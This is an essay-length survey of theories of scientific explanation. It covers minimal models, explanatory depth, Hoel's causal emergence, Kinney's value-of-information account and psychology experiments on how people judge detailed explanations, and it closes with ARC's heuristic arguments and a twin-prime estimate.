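Near its critical point, a fluid contains droplets inside bubbles inside larger droplets, at every scale down to the molecules, so each new grid looks much like the last. But most of the differences between one substance's forces and another's shrink with every round. Carbon dioxide, xenon and some magnets all end up at the same fixed point, a description that further rounds leave unchanged, and physicists can calculate β from how the procedure behaves nearby. Only two features of the original system still matter: how many dimensions it has, and the symmetry of the quantity that changes, such as the magnetization. A thin magnetic film, which is effectively two-dimensional, has an exponent of 1/8 instead. (Strictly, only an infinite system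 reaches the fixed point, but a real container holds enough molecules to come close.)

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) discuss models as bare as the Ising model, which contains no molecules and hardly resembles carbon dioxide. They argue that such a model can still explain how a real fluid behaves because physicists can show that all its differences from the fluid are irrelevant to that behaviour, not because of the features the two share.

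Molecular detail doesn't in itself make an explanation of carbon dioxide worse, since the long derivation that includes it does explain why carbon dioxide has the exponent it has. The derivation fails only when we ask about a different contrast, why carbon dioxide and xenon have the same exponent rather than different ones. The renormalization argument leaves out some details, but it also adds information that the derivation for carbon dioxide lacks, because it starts from the forces between particles and shows what would happen if those forces were different.

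### Lange's objection

Marc Lange replied to Batterman and Rice in 2015, and McKenna (2021) defends them in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. Lange's most serious objection is that Batterman and Rice rely on shared features after all. The Ising model and carbon dioxide have the same symmetry and number of dimensions, and going to the same fixed point is another feature they share. So we could say, much as Strevens would, that the model explains because it represents the important features accurately and omits the rest. People may also want to know why those features are important, but Lange thinks that an explanation of a fluid's behaviour by some symmetry is not incomplete just because it doesn't tell us where the symmetry came from.

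He also asks why the model should explain the fluid and not the reverse. Both belong to the same class, yet no physicist would explain the behaviour of the model, a grid of arrows, by citing a fluid such as carbon dioxide.

McKenna replies that Lange has picked the wrong explanandum. Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different systems behave alike. The model is one more instance of this pattern, so we don't have to say that it explains the fluid or that the fluid explains it. And if the pattern is the explanandum, an explanation must say why only symmetry and dimension matter. Batterman similarly argues that universality is the fact that the behaviour depends only on those two features, so merely listing them restates what we wanted to explain.

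This is a good reply about the pattern, but McKenna goes further and holds that without the renormalization argument we couldn't use the model to explain any particular system. That seems too strong. Ships' doctors could explain a sailor's scurvy by his lack of fresh fruit long before anyone knew why fruit mattered. The renormalization argument gives us more reason to trust the model, but, as Railton warned, an explanation that is easier to confirm doesn't necessarily explain better.

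Batterman and Rice set out to answer three questions: why the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that minimal models can explain without answers to these questions, and that renormalization alone couldn't answer them. He seems right about at least the third question, because renormalization shows that it matters whether a fluid has three dimensions, but not why carbon dioxide and xenon both have three.

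### Two accounts of depth

Many philosophers think that more general explanations are deeper, but they disagree about which kind of generality matters. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that a generalization is deeper if it would continue to hold under a wider range of interventions. They think we should want to know what the same object would have done under other conditions, and that covering more objects doesn't add depth.

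Galileo's law of falling bodies says that h = 4.9t², where h is the height of the drop in metres and t is the time in seconds. A stone dropped from 20 metres lands after about 2 seconds. The law still holds if we change the height, as long as the height is small compared with the radius of the Earth. But if we dropped the stone on Mars, it would take about 3.3 seconds. From Newton's laws we can derive, for short drops,

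h = (GM / 2R²) × t²,

where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the planet's mass and radius. This version holds on Mars too. It is deeper because it includes as variables two things that Galileo's law takes for granted.

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. One concerns how we bring a change about. Suppose a gardener uses a formula to predict a plant's height from the total water and fertilizer it received. The formula breaks down if she pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day. If she replaces the totals with weekly amounts, the formula will hold under more interventions, so describing the cause more finely makes the explanation deeper. A theory of the plant's physiology would be deeper still, although it might predict the height less accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that such merits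 can compete.

Weslake (2010) objects in *Explanatory Depth* that by this standard the deepest explanations will always come from fundamental physics, because its laws hold under every physically possible intervention. He wants to allow that explanations in other sciences can be deeper in at least one respect. He borrows an example from Woodward in which a gas expands while a heater keeps its temperature constant. If the volume doubles, the pressure halves. We could explain the new pressure with the gas law, or we could start from the position and momentum of every molecule, follow all the collisions, and add up the blows on the walls.

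The laws of mechanics apply to every arrangement of molecules, so someone with unlimited patience could use them to work out what would have happened if the molecules in a gas had started differently. Weslake therefore thinks people are mistaken when they defend the gas law, as they often do, by saying that it provides this information and the molecular account leaves it out.

Weslake himself proposes that depth is abstraction, meaning the range of possible situations to which an explanation as a whole applies. Mechanics covers more situations than the gas law. But the molecular explanation consists of mechanics plus one exact arrangement of molecules, so it applies only to a gas in that arrangement. The gas-law explanation applies to that gas and countless others. In Bradley's terms, Hitchcock and Woodward look at the generality of the link, while Weslake looks at the base and the link together.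 Weslake can therefore rank the two explanations in the opposite order from Hitchcock and Woodward, even if all three agree about what happens in the cylinder.

Weslake doesn't offer a way to measure abstraction, so he can call one explanation more abstract than another only if it applies everywhere the other does and in some further situations. This is enough to compare explanations of the gas, but often it can't rank two explanations. For example, explaining a trait by genes and explaining it by the organism's visible characteristics each leave out what the other includes, so neither explanation is more abstract.

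Like Strevens, Weslake also has to deal with "either this or that" explanations. For example, an explanation could combine the starting positions of the planets *or* the state of a gas with Newton's laws *or* the gas law. It would cover more situations than any sensible explanation of an orbit, but Weslake excludes it because half of it is redundant whenever we use it.

A harder case is a microscopic explanation that lists every arrangement of molecules compatible with the temperature and volume, and adds that the gas was in one of them. It seems to cover every gas that the gas law covers. Weslake replies that the gas law would also hold if molecules obeyed a different mechanics, so it covers more if we count worlds with other laws of physics. But it would be strange if the merit of using the gas law to explain an ordinary cylinder of gas depended on physically impossible gases. He admits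 that in some other cases the two kinds of explanation would explain equally well, and that we would then need some other reason to prefer the shorter one.

Even where Weslake can rank two explanations by abstraction, he gives no rule for how much invariance we should give up to gain abstraction. He thinks different sciences make this trade-off differently.

### Hoel's effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to calculate the best level of description for a given system. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he uses a measure called effective information. We set the system to a state chosen at random, with every possible state equally likely, and measure how much we can learn about that choice from the system's next state.

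Let n be the number of states, pᵢ the probabilities of the possible next states after we put the system into state i, and p̄ the average of these distributions over all n states. Then

EI = (1/n) × Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, in bits. It is the average of log₂(pᵢ/p̄) over the possible next states, weighted by pᵢ. If D is 0, being in state i makes no difference to what happens next.

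A finer description can score higher if the extra states have distinct effects. An on/off light switch scores 1 bit, while a dimmer with 256 settings, each giving a different brightness, scores 8 bits. The score is lower if a state's effects are random, or if several states have the same effects. In this respect, the score resembles a numerical version of proportionality.

In Hoel's simplest example, a system has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, it moves at random to one of those seven. From state 8, it always stays in state 8. Averaged over all eight starting states, the probability of ending up in state 1 is 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8, and the same is true of every other state. So:

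- each of states 1 to 7 contributes log₂((1/7) / (1/8)) = log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.193 bits
- state 8 contributes log₂(1 / (1/8)) = 3 bits
- EI = (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55)

If we group states 1 to 7 as A and rename state 8 as B, A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The average distribution is half and half, so each state contributes log₂(1 / (1/2)) = 1 bit, and EI is 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase like this causal emergence. It doesn't require randomness, because EI can also be low when many states lead to the same next state. He describes a completely deterministic network of six logic gates whose EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits when we group its parts.

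The extra 0.46 bits came entirely from changing how often we put the system into state 8, which was one trial in eight for the fine description and one in two for the coarse one. If we keep the odds at seven to one after grouping the states, the coarse description scores 0.54 bits, the same as the fine one. If we instead choose state 8 half the time in the fine description, its score rises to 1 bit. For fixed odds, grouping states can never increase this kind of information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a similar criticism.

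Giving every state equal odds also makes the result depend on how finely we happen to describe each part of the system. If state 8 turned out to be seven states that change into one another at random, the fine description would have 14 states and score 1 bit, so grouping would gain nothing. In Pearl's example, the same problem made the patient's outlook seem to get worse when someone listed his possible holidays.

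Hoel defends equal odds by comparing them to a randomized trial, in which experimenters decide who gets the treatment regardless of how common it is outside the trial. He has a good reason not to use observed frequencies, because this system never moves between A and B, and a person who only watched it would never find out how they differ. That justifies intervening on the system, but it doesn't justify intervening on every state equally often.

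He also compares causal models to communication channels. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry when we are free to choose how often to use each input. For the eight-state system, that is 1 bit. The coarse description reaches this capacity when we choose its states with equal odds, and the fine description also reaches it if we choose state 8 half the time.

Comolatti and Hoel tried many other measures of causal strength in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), and most of them also increased when they grouped states, even with the observed frequencies. Only overall effective information showed no gain in that case. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, concludes that causal emergence is not specific to one measure. But at least some of these gains arise because grouping states makes the effect coarser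 as well as the cause, so the comparison doesn't hold the explanandum fixed. From state 2, for example, the system has only a one in seven chance of moving to state 5, but it is certain to stay somewhere in A. We can work out that certainty from the fine description too.

Grouping can also merge states that have different effects, which is sometimes harmless. In another of Hoel's examples, seven states lead to one another with varying probabilities but never to the eighth, so their differences don't matter to anyone who only wants to know whether the system is in one of those seven states.

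It is less harmless if we change the first system slightly. Suppose that from state 7 the system now jumps to state 8 with a probability of 70%, and otherwise moves at random among states 1 to 7 as before. These are the scores for three descriptions:

| Description | Effective information |
| --- | --- |
| All eight states separately | 0.64 bits |
| States 1 to 6 together, state 7, state 8 | 0.69 bits |
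| States 1 to 7 together, state 8 | 0.76 bits |

The description that merges state 7 with the other six states has the highest score. According to this description, putting the system into the group leads to state 8 in 10% of cases. No single state in the group has that probability, since state 7 leads there directly 70% of the time and the other six never do. The 10% comes from Hoel's rule that intervening on a group means averaging over its members. That figure is right for someone who leaves the system to run and knows only that it is somewhere in the group, but someone who can choose the exact state needs to know that state 7 is different. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee have criticized Hoel's coarse interventions for being ambiguous in this way.

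*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) acknowledges criticism of the equal odds and replaces effective information with scores based on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. Hoel also stops looking for a single best scale. He starts from the finest description, merges states step by step, and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score. He discards groupings that are inconsistent with the fine-scale dynamics, although merging state 7 would probably pass that check, since the 10% is right for a system left to run.

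He still gives the states at each scale equal odds, and this still matters. One of his new scores is effective information divided by its maximum for that number of states. If we merge the seven random states of the original eight-state system one at a time, this score rises from 0.18 to 0.21, 0.25, 0.31, 0.41, 0.58 and finally 1. So we would have to credit a description that groups three of the seven states and leaves the other four separate, even though nothing distinguishes those three from the rest.

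### What detail is worth to a decision-maker

Whether we can safely merge state 7 with the others depends on what telling them apart would let us do. The philosopher David Kinney uses this idea to decide how much detail a causal explanation should include. He thinks an explanation has the right amount of detail for someone if it contains all the information she would pay for and none that she considers worthless.

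Kinney uses the example of Jones, a smoker who developed lung cancer. We could explain his cancer by saying that he smoked, or by saying how many cigarettes he smoked. Smith sells life insurance and has to decide whether to offer policies to people like Jones. If she never insures smokers, the number of cigarettes is worthless to her, so Kinney says she will prefer the shorter explanation. If she would insure some light smokers, the number is valuable, and she will prefer the longer one.

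Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy pays out $100,000 if the customer gets lung cancer. Suppose also that half of all smokers are light smokers, and that 10% of light smokers and 30% of heavy smokers get lung cancer. Smith knows that an applicant smokes, but not how much. She can sell him a policy or refuse, and if she refuses, she gains and loses nothing.

At a premium of $8,000, she would lose $2,000 on the average light smoker and $22,000 on the average heavy smoker. She should refuse either way, so there is no point in asking how much he smokes. At a premium of $12,000, she would gain $2,000 on a light smoker and lose $18,000 on a heavy one. Without more information, she should refuse, because she would lose $8,000 on average. But if she can find out how much he smokes, she can insure him only if he is a light smoker. This gives her a 50% chance of making $2,000, so the answer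 is worth up to $1,000 to her.

| Premium | Profit on a light smoker | Profit on a heavy smoker | Best choice without asking | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8,000 | −$2,000 | −$22,000 | Refuse | $0 |
| $12,000 | $2,000 | −$18,000 | Refuse | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | Either | $5,000 |
| $35,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | Sell | $0 |

The cigarettes are equally dangerous in every row. Only the premium changes, and the detail is valuable only if the premium is between $10,000 and $30,000.

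The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of choosing after learning it, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. This is never negative if the information is free, because we can always ignore it. That is a problem for Kinney, because if the number of cigarettes has no value to Smith, the two explanations should tie. To conclude that the shorter one is better, we have to count the effort of reading or remembering the number against the longer one. Railton and Bradley could accept this, because they already think that people leave details out for convenience.

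The account also needs its restriction to causes, because Smith would pay a lot to learn that an applicant has been coughing up blood, even though the coughing doesn't explain the applicant's cancer. Many people also want explanations when they have no decision to make. When a reader raised a similar point, Kinney replied that research with no practical use is extremely worthwhile, and that he was only trying to explain why we sometimes prefer coarse explanations.

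### Does this make explanatory goodness depend on the audience?

Suppose two insurers have the same beliefs about smoking and both ask why Jones got cancer rather than staying healthy, but one charges $8,000 and the other $12,000. Kinney would rank the two explanations differently for each insurer, whereas Woodward thinks the audience no longer matters once the contrast is fixed. Franklin-Hall has called an audience-independent criterion for the right amount of detail a "holy grail", but Kinney doesn't think it is worth looking for. He thinks nature determines which theories are true, but we choose among the many ways to express the truth according to what we care about.

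A person can still be wrong about how good an explanation is. The premium and the risks determine whether the number of cigarettes should change Smith's decision. Kinney, however, calculates the value of information from Smith's own beliefs. If she wrongly thought that light smoking was as dangerous as heavy smoking, she would consider the number worthless at any premium, and by this calculation an explanation without it would have the right amount of detail for her. It seems better to use the actual risks, so that the quality of an explanation depends on her aims but not on her mistakes about the risks.

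Someone who thinks the quality of an explanation never depends on its audience can say that the payoffs only affect which question an insurer has reason to ask. At $8,000, Smith has reason to ask why Jones got cancer when most non-smokers don't, and the answer is that he smoked. At $12,000, she also has reason to ask why he got it when most light smokers don't, and part of the answer is that he smoked heavily. Each answer is just as good whoever asks the question. This view accounts for Kinney's example and fits the practice of comparing explanations only when the contrast is the same. But it gives us no audience-independent way to decide which question to ask, and Kinney could reply that he was trying to explain that choice.

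The philosopher Angela Potochnik would give the audience a larger role. She thinks we should consider the part explanations play in communication, and that doing so undermines Strevens's idea of depth. How much detail people want is partly a psychological question, and Kinney has since run experiments on it with the psychologist Tania Lombrozo.

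## How people judge detailed explanations

Psychologists usually study how people judge added detail by showing them explanations that differ in one respect and asking which is more satisfying, or how good each one is. In some experiments people strongly prefer the explanation with fewer causes, and in others they prefer the longer, more complicated one. The kind of detail the experimenters added and the task they set explain much of this difference.

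### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors treating an alien called Treda, who had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes purple spots. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% said the most satisfying explanation was that Treda had Tritchet's syndrome.

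They may have been thinking about probability, since having two rare diseases is less likely than having one. So in a second experiment Lombrozo gave each of 144 students one set of figures for how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In a third, 108 students watched slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative. The table shows how many chose the single disease.

| Probability of the one disease : probability of the other two together | Share if choices had matched the probabilities | Students who read figures | Students who watched cases |
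| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The students responded to the probabilities, but those who read the figures behaved as if the single disease were about four times as likely as the alternative to begin with (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Their choice also seems to have affected what they remembered. Among those who watched cases at odds of 1:2, the students who chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while the others estimated 8%, close to the correct figure of about 7%.

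In a last experiment, Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. When told that 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of the students who saw the same figures without the 73. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Most people seem to have used the number of causes as a substitute for a probability they hadn't worked out.

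Later studies support this. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports experiments in which 2,820 people compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. They preferred the simple ones, but this preference often shrank or reversed when the experimenters gave them statistics about the causes.

Vrantsidis and colleagues, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, tested whether people prefer simpler explanations because they treat an explanation as neutral about any cause it doesn't mention. Suppose a clock keeps bad time in two ways. Misplaced spring plugs would account for both faults, and so would worn gears together with a winding malfunction. If each of the three problems has an independent probability of 1/2, then "only the plugs" and "only the gears and the winding" each have a probability of 1/8. But someone who ignores the absent causes will compare 1/2 with 1/4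 and think the simpler explanation is twice as probable.

Across four experiments, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes in total. For example, a doctor who says that depression caused a patient's insomnia, which caused her tiredness, has mentioned two causes but left only the depression unexplained. So even people who like simple explanations needn't object to more steps in a mechanism.

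### Rules of thumb that pull in opposite directions

Treda's diseases always cause their symptoms, so explanations with one disease and with two both fit the evidence perfectly. When causes are less reliable, people also have to judge how well each explanation fits. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argued that people use two opposed rules of thumb: they assume that an explanation with fewer causes was more probable to begin with, and that one with more causes fits the evidence better.

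The first study had 71 participants after exclusions, who answered questions about sick elves without being given any figures. Some judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. They favoured the single disease by a wide margin (d = 1.23, meaning the average preference was 1.23 standard deviations from neutral). Others judged which of two sick elves was more likely to develop both symptoms, and they favoured the elf with two diseases (d = 0.60).

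In the second study, with 66 participants, the diseases either always caused their symptoms or did so only some of the time. The researchers chose the percentages so that one disease was about as likely to produce both symptoms as two diseases were. The preference for a single disease was very strong (d = 1.95) when the diseases always caused their symptoms and about half as strong when they didn't.

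Johnson and colleagues then tried other topics, from ultraviolet waves to volleyball teams. People were more willing to accept several causes for social events than for physical ones. But when 390 people compared whole explanations, they still preferred a single cause on average, even for unreliable social causes. So the two rules of thumb can weaken the preference for simplicity, but they didn't reverse it in these experiments.

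### Real answers to real questions

In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked 235 people to rate 24 answers from Explain Like I'm Five, an online forum where people ask for simple explanations. The questions were about history, public health, law and social policy. Answers that seemed more complex got higher ratings (r = 0.49), and so did answers that cited more separate causes (r = 0.64). Good explainers may just tend to write more, so the team also ran a controlled experiment with 90 people and six questions.

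*Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) reproduces one of the six questions, which was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. Some participants read that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt. Others read that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. The rest read both answers joined together. Of the 90 participants, 75 gave the joined answers higher ratings on average, and the joined answer was not rated lower than either of its parts for any of the six questions.

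Lombrozo's students, by contrast, had to work out which diseases Treda had, and the two explanations competed. Zemla's participants read an answer that they probably assumed was true, and a joined answer included its parts instead of competing with them. If we already accept both halves, adding the second tells us more about what the outcome depended on without making the answer less probable. Each added cause was a plausible part of the answer, so these results don't show that people like unsupported causes.

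The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests that the participants may have learned that events like these have several causes. They did say beforehand that a good answer should mention several. But most of the joined answers mentioned more causes than people had asked for, and the ratings still didn't drop.

Lim and Oppenheimer think people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. They had 286 people read short stories about events, such as a university having a great year, with either one or three details of what happened. People expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when the story had three details (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale), a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The result is also hard to interpret, because three details give people more to explain, and they may cite extra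 causes just to account for the extra details.

People may prefer explanations with more causes even when they are explicitly comparing two cases. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that, when people explained why an effect occurred in one case and not in another, they preferred to cite several jointly sufficient factors rather than the one factor that differed. Suppose two forests are equally dry and one burns after someone drops a match. This finding suggests that people would rather mention the match and the drought together, whereas many philosophers would say that the match explains the difference.

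### Mechanisms and gaps

In *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues report five experiments in which people were less inclined to favour explanations with few causes when the explanations described mechanisms, that is, how the causes work. They suggest that a mechanism shows the nature of the causal relation, which gives people a way to judge an explanation besides how likely it is to be correct. An explanation with more causes can include more of this information.

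Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked a related question about completeness. In their first experiment, 51 people played teachers who had to mark students' explanations of invented events, such as why a machine called a Zindo narrows an aperture. They rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete):

| Form of the explanation | Example | Average rating |
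| --- | --- | --- |
| One cause | A valve opens, which narrows the aperture | 2.71 |
| A chain | A valve opens, which starts a pump, which narrows the aperture | 3.56 |
| Two separate causes | A valve opening narrows the aperture, and so does a pump starting | 3.02 |
| Two effects of one cause | A valve opening starts a pump, and it also narrows the aperture | 2.84 |

Adding an intermediate step raised the rating by 0.85, while adding a separate cause raised it by 0.31. A second experiment with 50 people used only the three longer forms, and the chains again did best. Korman and Khemlani think people find an explanation complete when they can picture it as a single sequence of events. The low rating in the last row could have a simpler explanation, which is that the valve also starting a pump has nothing to do with why the aperture narrows.

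Zemla's forum answers seem to contradict this, because answers with longer chains were not rated better (r = 0.08), while answers with more separate causes were. But the forum answers were already full paragraphs about familiar subjects, and participants rated how good they were. The Zindo explanations were a sentence or two about a machine nobody had heard of. A reader who has no idea how a valve could affect an aperture may get more from one intermediate step than a reader who already knows roughly how a fine works.

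### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested the effect of adding details that explain nothing. They described real psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. A good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside what they know when they imagine someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which just restates the finding. In half the cases, the researchers added that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why the curse occurs.

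The 81 people with no training in neuroscience rated the bad explanations about −0.7 on a scale from −3 to 3, but slightly above zero when these included an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience. The extra sentence made little difference to their ratings of good explanations. It also swayed 22 students taking a neuroscience course, but not the 48 experts, who rated the good explanations lower when the sentence was included.

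The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, which could have explained their higher ratings. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this in 2015 with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience independently raised the ratings. In a second study, people could usually pick the better of two explanations, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported in 2016 that the effect extended beyond psychology. People generally gave higher ratings to explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when the reference was irrelevant.

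Some experiments found no effect. In 2024 Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found that the effect was fairly small on average and varied a great deal. It was stronger for text than for brain images. It was also stronger when people could compare versions with and without the neuroscience, and when they rated their own satisfaction or understanding rather than giving a verdict as mock jurors.

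This helps explain why mechanisms are both useful and risky. A sentence about frontal lobe circuits looks like a mechanism, and people who can't tell whether it fills a gap may feel that it does. Craver's filler terms, such as "processing", probably seem explanatory for the same reason.

### Concrete and abstract explanations

Bechlivanidis and colleagues tested whether people prefer explanations that leave out details that made no difference to the outcome, as philosophers such as Strevens advise. In several experiments, participants rated explanations with concrete details higher than abstract versions of the same explanations. They often didn't lower their ratings when some of the details were causally irrelevant.

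People did object when the concrete version failed to convey the property that caused the outcome. For example, "She took two tablets from the blue box" is concrete, but it doesn't explain a recovery to someone who doesn't know what the tablets contained. Participants seem to have wanted to be able to recognize the causal property, and once they could, they didn't mind the extra detail.

These results go against the common assumption that ordinary people share Putnam's reaction to the molecular explanation of the peg. They don't test it directly, because a list of every molecule's position is harder to read than a few concrete details. People might accept an explanation that mentions the peg's colour but reject the list because it takes too much effort to read.

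### When detail makes a claim seem more probable

People can also misjudge probabilities because a detail supplies an explanation. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking 115 professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and its average estimate was 0.14%. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations, and its average was 0.47%. The second possibility is included in the first, so by the conjunction rule it can't be more probable.

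Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous example is Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics suspect that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". That probably explains some of the answers, but when Tversky and Kahneman wrote "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still made the mistake. Misreading can't easily explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one of the two possibilities.

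Lombrozo suggests that the invasion made the diplomatic break seem more likely because it explained why the break would happen. This is compatible with her own results, in which a second disease made an explanation seem less probable than it was. The second disease added nothing that a single disease couldn't account for, whereas the invasion supplied a motive for a break that otherwise seemed unprompted. Added detail can therefore raise or lower people's probability estimates, depending on whether it answers a question they already had.

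People can reasonably think that the longer story explains better, as the burst main pipe did for the flooded cellar. The forecasters' mistake was to judge the story more probable for that reason.

### What the listener can do with the answer

Kinney and Lombrozo propose that, when choosing between fine and coarse descriptions of a cause, people prefer the more compressed one unless it omits information relevant to a decision they expect to make. This preference gives detail a drawback that it lacked in Kinney's insurance example. In six studies published in 2024, with 2,364 participants, people's preferences matched the theory's predictions.

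Listeners can also infer what a speaker cares about from the details she includes. Someone who says that "living in an affluent neighbourhood with many children" increases bicycle sales, instead of just "living in a neighbourhood with many children", suggests that she cares about affluence when she makes decisions. Four experiments with 1,323 people supported this idea.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* builds such inferences into a mathematical theory. It starts with a listener who is unsure what happened, or unsure what causes what. When he hears "P because X", he rules out every possibility in which X didn't cause P, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

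P(w | message) ∝ P(w) if the message is true in w, and 0 otherwise.

Here w is one complete possibility, including the causal relations. A speaker then chooses her message with this listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener considers why she chose it.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob comes home to find his milk gone. Charlie, Dana or both drank it, and Alice knows that both did. Suppose Bob thinks the three possibilities are equally likely. If Alice says "because Charlie drank it", a literal-minded Bob rules out Dana acting alone and is left with a 50% chance that both drank it. A more sophisticated Bob will probably conclude that Dana didn't drink any, because otherwise Alice would have mentioned her. Bob wants to ask whoever drank the milk to stop, so Alice should name both.

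Halpern and Pearl's definition rules out that answer, since either roommate alone would explain the missing milk. The communication-first theory drops their ban on unnecessary parts, since the ordinary pressures of conversation should keep explanations short. It also drops their rule that an explanation must cite something the listener doesn't know. Suppose Bob knows that a house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but doesn't know whether either of these causes fires. "Because the roof was thatched" tells him which fact mattered. If the drought made no difference, mentioning it too would mislead him, even though it happened.

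The theory also suggests a more charitable reading of the neuroscience experiments. People usually assume that a writer mentions something because it is relevant, so a reader who knows little about the brain may reasonably infer that the frontal lobes matter to the answer, whereas an expert can see that they don't. This is consistent with the results, but nobody has shown that it explains them. *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, the Psychonomic Society's commentary on Zemla's work, makes a similar connection. Zemla found that people gave better ratings to answers that seemed to come from an expert, so ratings partly depend on how much people trust the person explaining.

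### Is a satisfying explanation a better one?

People can give high ratings to explanations that are wrong, so a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation is true. One of the answers about China's population relied on a falling death rate, but Zemla and colleagues note that the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Lombrozo's students also misremembered how common a disease was after choosing it.

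When we know an explanation is true, it is harder to say whether people's ratings are evidence of how good it is. Strevens's theory is about which explanations people should prefer, so a preference for concrete detail doesn't refute it, just as the conjunction fallacy doesn't refute the conjunction rule. But the conjunction rule follows from the definition of probability, and there is no such proof that idle detail makes explanations worse. Philosophers often defend that claim by saying that the shorter explanation plainly sounds better. Their defence is weaker if many people disagree, although the claim may still be true.

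The results also give little support to Bradley's view that every true detail improves an explanation. Participants often accepted irrelevant details, but the neuroscience experiments show that people also give circular explanations credit for details that don't help at all.

Even if the quality of an explanation depends on its audience, the audience's ratings may not be a reliable measure of it, because people often don't know whether an explanation has helped them. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Korman and Khemlani describe earlier work by Naomi Miyake, who found that people working out how a sewing machine makes a stitch alternated between feeling that they understood it and feeling that they didn't.

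A better test would be to give people either the short or the long explanation, then ask them to predict what would happen if part of the system were different. If the extra detail raises their ratings of the explanation but not the accuracy of their predictions, it has made the explanation more satisfying without helping them understand what the outcome depends on.

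## Arguments that can be overturned by further arguments

People can also improve their predictions without new observations, by thinking harder about what they already know. Mathematicians often have to do this. The definition of a prime number determines every fact about primes, but nobody can see all the consequences. When mathematicians can't find a proof, they can still make an estimate, and someone may later overturn it by pointing out a consequence everyone had missed.

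Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). It gives a best estimate under default assumptions, which later arguments may overturn. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they wrote the paper, wants to use such arguments to predict what neural networks will do in untested situations.

The main default is the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for two quantities X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages:

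E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

For two events, this becomes P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). We have no reason to guess that X and Y rise together or that one falls when the other rises, but we aren't claiming that they are independent. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the idea in much the same form in 2012.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we presume independence, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, so we should expect infinitely many pairs.

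Then someone points out that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 has the opposite effect. Independence implies that neither number is divisible by 3 in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases, but the true proportion is 1/3, because x has to leave a remainder of 2. We should therefore multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Larger primes matter less and less, and the combined correction is

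2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × ... ≈ 1.32.

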